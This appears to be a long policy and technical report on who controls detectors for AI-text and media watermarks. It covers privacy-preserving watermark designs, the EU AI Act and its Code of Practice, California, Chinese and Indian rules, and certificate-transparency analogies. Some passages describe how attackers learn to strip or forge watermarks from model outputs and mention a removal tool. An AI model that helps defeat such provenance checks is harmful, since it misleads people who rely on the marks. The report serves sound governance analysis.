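Han and Hashimoto propose a watermark for measuring how common AI writing is without exposing individual writers. It adapts a survey method for embarrassing questions, in which respondents randomise some of their answers so that no single answer gives them away. The watermark colours whole answers instead of single words:

1. The model writes a complete answer, and a keyed hash makes it green or red.
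2. If the answer is green, the provider delivers it.
3. If it is red, the provider delivers it with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise has the model write a new one, up to a set number of tries.

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, the provider keeps about 37% of red answers. If half of the model's answers would normally be green, about 73% of the answers it delivers are green, compared with 50% of texts from elsewhere. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a cover letter came from the model, learning that it is green raises this only to 14%. But if 5,500 of 10,000 cover letters are green, about 22% of the 10,000 probably came from the model. In one of Han and Hashimoto's tests, such estimates were typically off by about four percentage points.

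The same limit weakens account-level tracing. With ε = 1, one text can raise the probability that any particular key was used by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. If a million equally likely accounts had separate keys, the probability that any one of them produced the text could rise to at most about 7.4 in a million.

This protection applies to each text separately, so it weakens for people who publish a lot. If the model wrote all 100 posts on a blog, about 73 of them would be green on average. A set of 100 unmarked posts would have at least that many green ones only a few times in a million. The provider also has to generate about 1.5 answers for every one it delivers. The law firm would learn almost nothing about its memo, so the scheme can't replace a detector for single documents. It would suit a researcher who wants to know how much of the web is AI-written.

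### Limits on tracing

Aremu and colleagues accept that an authorised search for a stated purpose, such as finding the account behind a fraud, is a legitimate use of a watermark. But they worry that an authority might receive the detectors and the list of keys for one investigation and keep them afterwards. It could then follow the same accounts indefinitely, wherever their texts appear. They show that this is technically possible, but not that anyone has done it.

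They propose limits on three things, none of which they have tested:

- How many accounts share a key. A group key reveals only the group, though writing style may still reveal the person.
- How long a key lasts. Changing keys every month would leave an outsider only a month to collect training texts. It wouldn't stop the provider unless it also deleted its record of who had the old keys.
- Who may query the detectors and see the list of keys, and for what purpose. This does nothing to restrain the people who keep their access.

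They also want rules on who can authorise repeated tracing and a way for affected users to contest it. Providers should disclose how they assign keys. Researchers who propose a watermark should report how easily it identifies accounts as well as how well it survives editing.

A provider could reduce the risk further by never handing over its keys. An investigator with a court order would submit one text, and the provider would say whether it matched a particular account. The investigator would need a new order for each additional text.

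The best argument for separate keys is that they could replace stored chats as a way to trace people. A list of keys contains no conversations, so a provider that kept the list and deleted its users' chats could still help to trace a death threat a year later, and this would be less intrusive than storing everything people write with a chatbot. But it would be an improvement only if the provider did delete the chats, and a provider that found both useful would have little reason to. As long as providers keep recent conversations, they can investigate most current abuse without separate keys, and one shared key is the safer default.

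## What does the law require of those who run detectors?

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI in the European Union to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and to ensure that the output is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as that is technically feasible. The law doesn't yet require them to let people check a file privately or to prove that the result is right.

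The article doesn't mention detectors or who may use them, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover both. Under the guidelines, to comply with the article, a provider must mark its output and offer a way to detect the mark to anyone who may come across the content. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

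### Dates, exemptions and fines

Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union amended the Act in July to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, so the grace period for older chatbots and image generators has only just ended. Providers don't have to mark earlier output. A memo that a chatbot wrote in July 2026, or that an older chatbot wrote in November, can therefore lawfully be unmarked.

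Some new output can also go unmarked. The Commission exempts spellchecking, light stylistic polishing, transcripts and AI translations, because they don't substantially change what a person wrote or said. It also exempts strictly technical output that an industrial or business system produces for a small, fixed group of professionals, as long as safeguards keep it inside the organisation. If such a report leaks, a negative result from a detector is no evidence that a person wrote it.

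A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies). Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the responsible authority. For a chatbot built on the provider's own general-purpose model, that authority is the European Commission's AI Office.

For confidential files, the most important passage in the guidelines covers where the detector runs. The European Commission wants providers to rely on publicly available industry standards that let anyone build a detector, ideally one that runs on the checker's own device, even on an isolated network. Where no such standard exists, as with watermarks, a provider may use its own detector temporarily, but should stop once there is a standard detector that works for every provider, protects privacy and runs locally. C2PA already comes close to this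 for files with signed metadata, but text watermarks have nothing comparable. The Commission has set no deadline, so the temporary permission could last for years.

### What the Code requires of a detector

The Code of Practice of June 2026 turns the article into specific measures. Signing it is voluntary. In the Code, the European Commission uses "will" for what signatories must do to comply, and "encouraged" or "may" for what is optional.

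A signatory will provide a way to detect every kind of mark it uses, in at least one of three forms (measure 2.1.1):

- a public specification from which anyone can build a detector
- software that people can run themselves
- a cloud service

The first two can let people check a file without sending it to anyone else, but the Code leaves the choice to the signatory. It only encourages companies that release software to make it run on ordinary devices. With today's text watermarks, a company that wants to protect its secret key will in practice choose the cloud service.

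Detection will be free, except that companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very large numbers of requests if their detector is expensive to run. But every signatory will give regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups free access with no limit on volume. Unlimited access is in tension with measure 3.3, which encourages rate limits to defend against attacks. A company could do both by limiting ordinary accounts and lifting the limit for organisations it has verified.

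The general public will have access to the detector if they may see the content (measure 2.1.2). The narrower of two exceptions covers AI systems in professional settings whose output reaches only a limited group. If effective safeguards stop that output from spreading further, the provider may restrict the detector to the same group.

The other exception covers watermarks in free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, as opposed to text in a PDF, Word or HTML file. A signatory may restrict access to these detectors to the extent that they are less reliable and could mislead people, but it will still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on this exception. The Code lists much the same groups as those with unlimited free access, but introduces them with the word "including", which suggests that other experts may qualify. A law firm could therefore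 argue that it qualifies, though a provider could reasonably disagree.

The restriction has no fixed end date and lasts until more reliable methods have become the state of the art. The Code doesn't settle whether the restriction applies when somebody saves a chatbot's answer as a PDF. The text is then no longer free-form, but its watermark still comes from a technique for free-form text. A provider would probably treat its detector as restricted either way.

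Signatories will also present results in a way ordinary people can understand and state whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else (measure 2.3). They may show which parts of a file are AI-made. The Code encourages them to give the most detailed results only to some users, to avoid confusing the public. This would also deny attackers the scores that Milis and colleagues found most useful for attacks.

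Anyone who checks content will be able to request and download a digitally signed copy of the result, with a hash of the content, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector. This will make it hard for the company running the detector to deny the result later. But the company doesn't have to commit to a watermark key in advance or prove that it used the right one.

The Code also does not clearly require companies to publish their error rates. Signatories will measure accuracy on content of different lengths and kinds, and give their compliance documents to the authorities on a reasoned request. So a provider that withholds its error rates from the public, as Anthropic has, may still comply.

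### What happens to the file, and to the detector

Under measure 2.1.3 of the Code, a detection service will use submitted content only to look for marks, apart from a few listed purposes such as security, and will delete it immediately afterwards. It may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited period to prevent abuse. It is debatable whether this exception covers the "media signature" that Google keeps for 24 hours. The signature isn't a verbatim copy, which the Code forbids services to keep, but like other fingerprints it can reveal more than a traffic log.

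The Code also encourages companies, where technically feasible, to ask only for a derivative of the content "that does not give access to the semantics". VOW's blinded values fit this description well, but embeddings and hashes of short word sequences don't, because the provider could often recover the text from them.

A company may retire an old detector only if the replacement works at least as well and still recognises content marked earlier (measure 2.1.4). If it stops without a replacement, for instance because it goes out of business, it will hand the detector to the authorities in confidence. Only the authorities can then read the old marks, so a newspaper or court would need their help.

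Logging remains optional, and a company can't rely on it alone (measure 1.1.3). A company that does use logging for detection will record only its models' output, not prompts, limit how long it keeps the entries and protect journalists' sources. It will also give users control over what it logs. That is good for privacy, but someone who intends to pass off a chatbot's work as their own could presumably opt out.

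### Would a portal be enough?

An ordinary upload portal can meet every mandatory detection measure in the Code. The cryptographic designs mostly help with things the Code only encourages or doesn't mention.

| What the Code covers | Status | Ordinary upload portal | Design that does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free detector for each mark | Required | Enough | None needed |
| Detector that runs locally | Encouraged | No | Hidden signature, published network |
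| Signed result with hash and timestamp | Required | Enough | VOW and PVMark, which also prove the calculation |
| Immediate deletion of content | Required | Enough, if the operator keeps its word | VOW, because the provider never sees the text |
| Derivative that hides the meaning | Encouraged | No | VOW |
| Handover if the company closes | Required | Enough | Hidden signature, because everyone still has the detector |

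A company that used a hidden signature as its only text watermark would have trouble meeting other measures. Watermarking has to work, at least at a basic level, on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, but the signature of Fairoze and colleagues needs about 1,000. Measure 3.3 also lists synonyms, insertions, deletions and paraphrasing among the changes that marks should survive as far as feasible, and a hidden signature survives hardly any of them. So although the law encourages detectors that anyone can run, its requirements for short and edited text favour watermarks with secret keys.

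VOW is a better fit because it keeps a statistical watermark. It would need a small change for the signed result, since a provider that never sees the text can't sign a hash of it. The provider could instead sign a hash of the blinded values, which the checker's own record would connect to the text, and a regulator should accept this.

Requirements could become stricter as the technology improves. Providers have to keep up with the state of the art, which the guidelines define as accepted good practice that needn't include experimental research. No provider has deployed VOW or PVMark, so neither counts as state of the art yet. A provider would have to adopt such a protocol voluntarily before regulators could expect it of others.

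The Code describes the use of classifiers, which it calls "forensic detection", as too immature to meet the law's quality requirements. That assessment is already out of date. For English prose, the results of Desai and colleagues suggest that the best classifiers now outperform a watermark on edited text. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, and this assessment would be a good one to reconsider.

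### Making detectors work together by February 2027

By 2 February 2027, signatories will have to spare people from trying one company's detector after another (measure 3.4). They can choose among several solutions, which differ in how many companies see the file:

- A standard interface passes a query to the relevant detectors. If nobody knows which ones are relevant, the file may go to all of them.
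- A "signpost" is a mark in the content that anyone can read and that names the right detector. The checker can read it privately and then contact one company.
- A shared detector, run by a group of signatories, looks for all their marks at once. Only its operator needs to see the file, but that operator sees everything.

Companies may also propose something else that works as well.

A signpost is the best of these for confidential files. It also needs very little room, because seven bits are enough to tell 128 companies apart. But anyone who can read "ask Anthropic" in a text learns that Claude was probably involved, so the signpost would act as a crude public detector. A forger could probably copy it, too. Companies that restrict their text detectors because errors could mislead people therefore have a reason to avoid signposts in text.

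Google is well placed to offer a shared detector because its portal already reads several companies' marks. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names ElevenLabs as a partner. To satisfy the Code, a shared detector would have to be run by a consortium open to any other signatory, including small companies.

### Who has signed

On 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Most had signed only the part about visible labels, which concerns organisations that publish AI content. The part about marks and detectors had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, xAI, Adobe, Midjourney and DeepSeek weren't on the list.

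These companies must still obey Article 50. The Commission expects them to explain how their own methods comply, for example by comparing those methods with the Code, and warns that they may get more requests for information. But they haven't promised free, unlimited access to their detectors or immediate deletion, so a user who wants either would have to argue from the article itself and from general data protection law.

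Signing the code doesn't guarantee a finished product either. In July, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) described Meta's tool for recognising its own AI images as a "research demo".

### California: a public detector, but not for text

California's AI Transparency Act also requires free detectors. It covers generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. The Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)*, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

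The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2* requires covered providers to offer a tool that shows whether their system created or altered an image, video or audio file, but the tool doesn't have to cover text. According to TechInformed, a company can fall under the law because of a system that writes text, but its duties still apply only to the other media. The law therefore doesn't require OpenAI or Anthropic to give people in California a way to check whether its system wrote a memo.

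For pictures and sound, the Act is stricter than the EU Code in some ways. The tool must be open to the public, and a provider may set only reasonable limits on access, in response to "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity" of its AI system. Unlike in the EU, a provider can't restrict a detector merely because its results might mislead people. California also requires the tool to accept uploads or links and to have an interface that people can use without visiting the provider's website. Google bans bulk checking by software on its portal, so the portal probably doesn't meet the interface requirement by itself, though Google could meet it through another product.

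A section of California law forbids providers to collect or retain personal information from people who use the tool, except for contact details from those who give feedback and agree to be contacted. A compulsory login seems hard to reconcile with this rule, because an account normally identifies its owner. The EU Code allows a detection service to process some personal data for security. The California section also forbids providers to keep submitted content for longer than they need to comply with the section, but unlike the Code, it doesn't explicitly forbid them to use the content for something else in the meantime.

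The Act's marking rules carry more risk for the people who make content. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-made pictures, video and audio. Where feasible, the disclosure includes the provider's name, the system, the time and a unique identifier. A provider that stored each identifier with an account could trace a picture to a customer. The detection tool must not reveal personal data it finds in the file, but the provider could still look up the identifier internally. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines say that providers shouldn't process information about who created the content for marking and detection.

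Penalties are much lower than in the EU. Each violation costs $5,000 a day, so a company that offered no detector for a year would owe about $1.8 million. TechInformed reported that lawmakers were already considering changes to several requirements when the Act took effect.

### China and India: platforms do the checking

China and India put much of the work on the platforms where people post content. China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels in many cases and to record the content's AI origin in the file's metadata. When somebody uploads a file, the platform has to check this metadata and label the post in one of three ways:

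- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-made, the label states this.
- If the metadata doesn't, but the uploader declares that AI made it, the label calls it possibly AI-made.
- If neither applies but the platform finds other traces of AI, the label calls it suspected AI content.

These labels show readers how strong the evidence is, unlike a plain "made with AI" label. But metadata is easy to remove, and the measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. The measures also allow an AI service to supply content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep records about that user for at least six months, which provides a way to trace them.

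India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. Social media platforms with at least five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use reasonable technical measures to verify the answer, and label synthetic content. Like California's rules, India's apply to realistic pictures, video and sound but not to ordinary text. Verifying an uploader's answer is difficult if the platform can't read other companies' watermarks. Platforms will therefore probably rely on metadata and classifiers, and a classifier's mistake could cause a genuine photograph to be publicly labelled as synthetic.

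Under both systems, readers don't have to run a detector themselves, so many more people will see a result. But neither system requires AI companies to offer the public a detector, and a platform's label doesn't help with a file that nobody has posted. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, although its separate rules for very large platforms may require more. California will move closer to the Asian approach on 1 January 2027, when large platforms must check posted content for standard provenance records and show users what they find.

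### A newspaper with a leaked memo and a leaked photograph

Suppose an anonymous source sends a newspaper in Paris a PDF and a photograph. The PDF is a memo of about 1,000 tokens in which managers discuss hiding a fault in a machine. The photograph shows the damaged machine with two workers beside it. The newspaper wants to know whether AI made either file.

It should first read any signed metadata in both files on an offline computer. The Code requires signatories to use an established metadata standard that allows open checking, so no company needs to learn about the leak at this stage. The source may have removed the metadata to stay anonymous, so finding none would mean little.

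To test the memo for a watermark, the newspaper needs access to restricted detectors. The Code lists media organisations as experts, so signatories must give the newspaper access once they have verified it, and checking the memo is free. If a company refuses, the newspaper can complain to the AI Office or another responsible authority, but it probably won't get a decision before it has to publish. California's Act doesn't help, because it doesn't cover text such as the memo.

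Before sending the memo, the newspaper can copy the text out of the PDF, which leaves the file's hidden data behind, and replace the names. If a watermark depends on each token and the four before it, changing one token disturbs at most five positions. Replacing ten one-token names would affect at most 50 of the 1,000 positions, so a reasonably strong watermark should survive.

But the company running the detector would still read the rest. If the newspaper asked five companies, all five would receive the memo. They would have to delete it immediately, but could keep traffic logs showing that the newspaper had checked something that day. The Code mentions protecting journalists' sources in its rules on logging output, but not in its rules on detection services.

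The managers might also have used an AI system that only company staff can access, and its provider may have restricted the detector to the same people. The newspaper could reply that the leak proves the safeguards failed and that the media "always" get free access under the Code. The newspaper has the better argument, but the Code doesn't address leaks.

A negative result would be weak evidence, partly because the law doesn't require a mark if the managers used an older chatbot before December or had AI translate a draft. A positive result wouldn't show that the memo is fake, since real managers also write memos with chatbots.

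The photograph is easier to check because the law gives the public access to image detectors. Measure 3.3 requires detection to keep working when someone blurs faces for privacy, so the newspaper can blur both workers' faces before uploading the picture. It should upload the file instead of giving the detector a link, since a link would require putting the leaked picture online.

Midjourney and xAI haven't signed the EU Code, but California's law requires them to offer a free public image detector if they have more than a million monthly users. A newspaper in Paris can use these detectors too, as long as the companies don't block visitors from outside California.

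If the newspaper later publishes a signed result for the original file, the hash in that result could identify the source. A company that suspects a leaker can give each employee a slightly different copy of a document, keep a hash of every copy, and look for the one that matches. The newspaper can avoid a match by changing the names or blurring the faces before it submits the file, because the hash covers the submitted version. It would then have to keep the altered version so that others could later confirm what the detector had tested.

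## Who should hold the power to check?

When the newspaper in Paris tests its leaked memo, one AI company decides almost everything about the result. It marked the text, keeps the key, chose how strong the evidence has to be and decided whether to let the newspaper in. Anyone who disputes the answer has to complain to the same company. These are separate jobs, and other organisations could do some of them:

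| Job | Who could do it besides the provider | What a bad holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Making the mark | Nobody, for the provider's own service | Leave some output unmarked |
| Holding the key | A trustee, or several who each hold a part | Forge the mark or leak the key |
| Running the detector | Anyone with the key | Give false or selective answers |
| Setting the threshold | A regulator, or the checker | Accuse too many people or miss too much |
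| Admitting users | An accreditation body | Shut out critics |
| Publishing error rates | An independent laboratory | Hide a bad result |
| Hearing appeals | A court or an ombudsman | Protect an earlier answer |

With today's text watermarks, a provider can share its key but can't give it up, because the model uses the key whenever it writes. A trustee would therefore be another keyholder who could forge the watermark. Someone else can take over the last four jobs without having the key.

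Providers could reasonably let checkers choose the threshold, because the choice depends on a value judgement about how many innocent people a test may accuse in order to catch more AI text. A university that tests thousands of essays needs a strict setting, while a fact-checker with one document and plenty of other evidence may prefer a looser one. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google's published detector for SynthID-Text has two thresholds and can return "uncertain". A provider could offer two or three published error rates and require the checker to choose one before the test. This would give attackers slightly more information than a plain yes or no, but much less than a score would.

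### The case against leaving it all to the companies

One worry is that a company will deny making something embarrassing. In January 2026 the White House's account on X posted a picture of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the Homeland Security Secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* (2026) describes what happened when its reporters asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to look for a SynthID watermark:

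1. Gemini reported that Google's AI had probably made or altered the crying picture, and The Intercept published a story about it.
2. Google couldn't reproduce the result and asked the reporters to try again. This time Gemini called the picture authentic and didn't mention SynthID.
3. In a third test, Gemini did mention SynthID and answered that Google's AI had not made the picture.

Google never explained why the two answers contradicted each other. It could have changed the answer on purpose, but nothing shows that it did, and the first answer may have been the mistake. The reporters also hadn't kept the exact wording of their first request. Google's detector has exposed other political fakes, including a supposed photograph of the arrest of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, even though a positive result linked Google's AI to the fake. But only Google could test for the watermark reliably,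 so no outsider could determine which answer was right.

Ordinary audits might not catch it either. An auditor could submit 1,000 harmless texts from a company's model and get 1,000 honest answers, while the company lied about the one text that could make it lose a lawsuit. To test for this, the auditor would have to submit texts that look damaging without the company knowing they came from an auditor. With a protocol such as VOW, the company can't single out damaging texts to lie about, because it never sees the text being checked.

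Companies' control over access is better documented. Google's *SynthID Detector* announced the company's portal in May 2025, but the public had to wait almost 17 months for access. OpenAI built a text watermark and was still withholding it in 2024. It had also withdrawn a detector in July 2023, six months after launch, but that tool was a classifier, and its low accuracy was a good reason to withdraw it. In these cases, companies restricted tools for everybody. Refusing access to one particular critic would be worse, but so far that is only a possibility.

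Outsiders need to be able to use a detector to measure its errors. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) describes a fault that the fact-checking site Lead Stories found in Gemini's SynthID check. Schenk made a picture of a robot with Gemini, photographed himself with a phone, and made a short video of each. In each of four chats, he uploaded a real file and an AI-made one and asked about them in turn. Every time, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. When the real photograph came first, Gemini reported no watermark in the AI picture, and when the AI picture came first, it reported a watermark in the real photograph. Colleagues got the same result with other files. Google had fixed the fault by 16 July 2026.

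One argument for open access is that a few people with a phone and a free account found a serious error that Google had apparently missed. Far fewer people can look for a similar fault in Claude's text detector. Approved researchers could measure its error rates and publish them if Anthropic's terms allow it. Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September that no provider had disclosed how its text detector was calibrated. OpenAI has since published some figures for textGrain, so the complaint now applies mainly to Anthropic and Google.

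Cost is a poor excuse for a provider not to test how its watermark affects output. Nemecek and colleagues ran the published SynthID-Text code on two open models. For each of 500 prompts, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without it, using a different random seed for the second. The watermark changed the prose no more than a new seed did. On 364 programming problems, it had no measurable effect on one model but lowered the other's share of correct programs by about three percentage points. The detector did little better than chance at finding the watermark in code. A provider could run the same comparison on its own model by changing one setting. It could also disclose whether it turns the watermark off for code, which outsiders currently can't tell.

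The last objection concerns people who lose a job or a degree over a positive result. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a commentary from United Nations University, notes that a professor, hiring manager or court may act on a mark without reading the provider's help page, where Anthropic warns that a mark is "not fully conclusive". Courts are better prepared than universities, according to *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, because lawyers can call experts to dispute statistical evidence and a judge presides. None of these works reports a person wrongly punished over a text watermark, and few organisations have had access for long. But there is currently no independent appeal, and it would be better to set one up before the first disputed case.

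### What an appeal would need

An appeal is possible only if somebody can repeat the test. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) recommends that providers keep a record of every version of a watermark, including the key and detector version, the dates it was in use, the models it worked with and its calibration. The person accused would also need the exact text the accuser submitted and the error rate for texts of that kind and length.

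An appeals body could then test whether something unusual about the text had caused the result. It would give the provider N random keys that have nothing to do with the watermark, and the provider would run the detector on the disputed text with each of them. If m of these keys score at least as high as the real one, the estimated p-value (the probability that this text would score so high if it carried no watermark) is

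p = (m + 1) / (N + 1)

If 150 of 9,999 random keys score as high as the real key, p is about 1.5%. If none do, p is 0.01%. A repetitive text can get a high score by accident, but it should do so with many of the random keys too. The test assumes that the real key is no more prone to false alarms than the others, so the appeals body should also have the provider run the real key on a few thousand human-written texts. Somebody independent would have to watch both tests, or the provider would have to prove that its calculations were correct with a system such as PVMark.

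Even a correct result wouldn't settle most disputes. If a student admits to using Claude to polish an essay, the question is whether the university's rules allow it, which a watermark can't show.

### The companies' reply

The companies can reply that somebody has to keep the key safe, and that every additional keyholder makes a leak more likely. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking the key in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1% with one holder, about 10% with ten and about 40% with fifty. In *SynthID-Image*, a paper on Google's image watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) suggest limiting how fast people can query the detector and giving trusted customers only the software that adds the mark.

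This is a good argument against sending copies of the key to every approved newspaper, but a weaker argument that only the provider can protect it. Banks and certificate authorities routinely keep valuable keys in special hardware. Claude also marks text that customers get through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the key presumably has to be available wherever those copies of the model run.

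A secret key doesn't fully protect a watermark. United Nations University cites work from ETH Zurich in which attackers learned enough about a watermark from the model's answers to remove or forge it more than 80% of the time, for less than $50. They needed neither the key nor a detector. The ETH researchers attacked green-list schemes, so the 80% figure may not apply to Claude or Gemini.

The companies can also argue that they are answerable for misuse. Regulators can fine a provider that fails to offer a working detector, but it is less clear what a wrongly accused student could get from the company, especially if its help page had warned against relying on the result.

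Outsiders have been able to check one of Anthropic's claims about Claude's watermark, that it adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and Nemecek and colleagues report that the evidence so far supports this claim. They blame much of the hostility to the watermark on Anthropic's other claims, which outsiders could not check. Within a week of the announcement, a tool advertised as removing the watermark had collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Independent testing might therefore help the companies as well as their critics.

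Even if the companies are right about the key, their argument applies only to jobs that require the key. They can keep it secret while somebody else decides who can use the detector, publishes error rates and hears appeals.

### When competitors use Google's watermark

Much of the power to check pictures, video and sound is moving to a single company, Google. Nvidia adopted Google's SynthID watermark in 2025. By May 2026, OpenAI, Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs had also adopted it, according to InfoQ (2026), and Google DeepMind says Apple will be next.

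Checkers benefit from a tool that searches for several companies' marks at once, as Google's portal now does. In a small test of separate tools, eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* found that Gemini missed a picture made by ChatGPT, while OpenAI's tool missed pictures made by Gemini and a screenshot of an OpenAI picture.

The companies have disclosed little about who holds the secrets. SynthID's image watermark uses one neural network to add the mark and another to find it, so control depends largely on who has the networks.

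| Mark | Who is known to offer a check | Who controls the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pictures, video and sound | Google | Google |
| OpenAI's pictures and sound | OpenAI and Google | Not clearly disclosed |
| Nvidia's and Kakao's media | Google | Not clearly disclosed |
| Gemini's text | Nobody, for outsiders | Google |
| Claude's text | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT's text | OpenAI | OpenAI |

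Gowal and colleagues write that Google offers partners a separate version, SynthID-O. A leak at one company need not affect the others if each partner has its own networks, but if the networks are close copies, somebody who learns to remove one company's mark may be able to remove all the partners' marks. For this reason, *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024), an early proposal published by Brookings, recommended a distinct watermark for every model. An outage or a mistake in Google's detector could also affect checks on several companies' pictures at once, although OpenAI has its own tool.

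Dependence on a competitor is a slower problem. If Google changed its terms or stopped supporting an old version, a partner might have to change its watermark, and people would still need a detector for the pictures it had already marked. Google can also see which pictures people bring to its portal, which may show it how its competitors' products spread. It also has a business interest in detection, because it offers companies a separate service that looks for visual traces of AI in pictures from its own and other popular models. Nothing suggests that Google has treated a partner unfairly, and the partners presumably have contracts that outsiders can't see.

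Anthropic took a safer approach for text by running its own detector, although it based its watermark on a method that Google had published. Companies can therefore share a method, and even a website, without one company controlling every key.

### Models that nobody marks

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a watermark. If the developer included one in the software, users can sometimes remove it by deleting a few lines of code, as Srinivasan notes. Building the watermark into the model itself would help, but in 2024 it was an open question whether this could work for language models without being easy to undo.

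Whoever controls the detectors therefore controls only part of the evidence. Suppose 70% of the AI text in some collection comes from services that mark their output, and the detectors find 80% of that. They then find 56% of all the AI text, and probably a much smaller share of the text from people trying to hide their use of AI. A company with a closed detector has a lot of power over a student who pasted in an answer from Claude, but hardly any over a propaganda agency that runs its own model.

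This also limits what any new institution could achieve. An expensive international body makes little sense if it would mainly catch careless users of the best-known chatbots.

### The precedent of web certificates

The web has dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate authority to vouch that the site's public key belongs to the bank. A browser accepts more than a hundred of these authorities' certificates, and for most purposes any one of the authorities can vouch for any website, so a single bad authority can endanger everyone.

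In 2011 somebody broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Attackers used one for Google's domain to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks before the public learned of it. Browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, and the company went bankrupt.

Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs:

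1. The authority submits each new certificate to a log, which returns a signed promise to include it.
2. The log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. It signs that final hash.
3. If anyone changes an old entry, the final hash changes too, so people who kept the earlier one will notice.
4. Website owners search the logs for certificates in their name that they didn't order.

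Proving that an entry is in the log takes one hash per level of the log's hash tree, so the proof for a log of a billion entries is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. In 2015 the logs showed that the authority Symantec had issued an unauthorised certificate for Google's domain. In 2018 Google's browser, Chrome, began requiring new certificates to be logged and stopped trusting Symantec's old ones.

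AI companies could use such a log for their detectors. Each entry would record a detector's version, a commitment to its key, its threshold and its measured error rates. A company then couldn't quietly change the threshold before a lawsuit or deny that it had used a certain key. The log would be cheap to run and wouldn't need to contain anyone's documents.

However, AI detection lacks two things that made the web's system work. A website owner knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one and prove it is false. A writer who sees a false result knows it is wrong but usually can't prove it, so a log would be better at exposing hidden changes than mistakes. Browser makers could also drop a bad authority because websites could buy certificates elsewhere, but a newspaper that distrusts Anthropic's detector can't take Claude's text to a competitor. Courts and universities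 could put some pressure on a provider that publishes no error rates by refusing to accept its results.

The web's system also gave a few browser makers great power over the authorities, much as C2PA's trust list gives power to an industry coalition. The browser makers have often used that power well, but website owners did not elect them.

### Five arrangements compared

In the table, "privacy" means the privacy of the person who checks. "Open to all" has two rows because an upload site works very differently from a detector that anyone can run themselves.

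| Arrangement | Privacy | Resistance to forgery | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company only | Low | High | None | Lowest |
| Vetted experts | Low | High, if experts can only send queries | Low | Moderate, because of vetting |
| Shared body of companies | Low, one operator may see everything | Medium, if it stores many keys | From each company, but not from the industry | Moderate, shared |
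| Regulator or trustee | Depends on who runs the test | Medium, higher if several trustees split the key | High, if no government controls it | High |
| Open to all, by upload | Low | Fairly high, with yes-or-no answers and limits | Low | Moderate |
| Open to all, with a public key | High | High, if the scheme is sound | High | Low per check, but it misses short and edited texts |

Leaving all checking to the company is acceptable when it only wants to monitor its own model, but it is the worst option when the results will be used as evidence against other people. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, raises the general objection that when only one organisation can verify a watermark, auditors and the public have no independent way to hold that organisation to account.

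OpenAI and Anthropic let vetted experts use their text detectors. This gives fact-checkers access without opening the detectors to everyone, but the company still chooses the experts and calculates the result. An outside body could choose the experts instead. For example, fact-checking networks already assess their members against published standards, and a provider could accept membership as proof of eligibility.

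Vetting each organisation once for all providers would also save money. If 20,000 organisations apply and each application takes two hours to vet, one provider would need 40,000 hours, or about 24 full-time staff for a year. Five providers vetting separately would do the same work five times. A provider could still suspend a user who attacked the detector, but it should have to give reasons and let the user appeal.

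Some experts don't need verdicts on individual texts. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* compares watermarks to wastewater tests, which show how common a disease is in a city without testing any particular resident. A university could measure what share of its essays carries a watermark and change its assignments accordingly. It would still have to protect the essays, but a few wrong results would matter much less because nobody would be punished over them.

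Srinivasan proposed a trusted organisation, shared by companies, that would set standards and keep a public register of marked models and their detectors. It could also run the detectors, or take them over when a company closed. Srinivasan based the idea on ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names and gives governments, companies and civil society a say.

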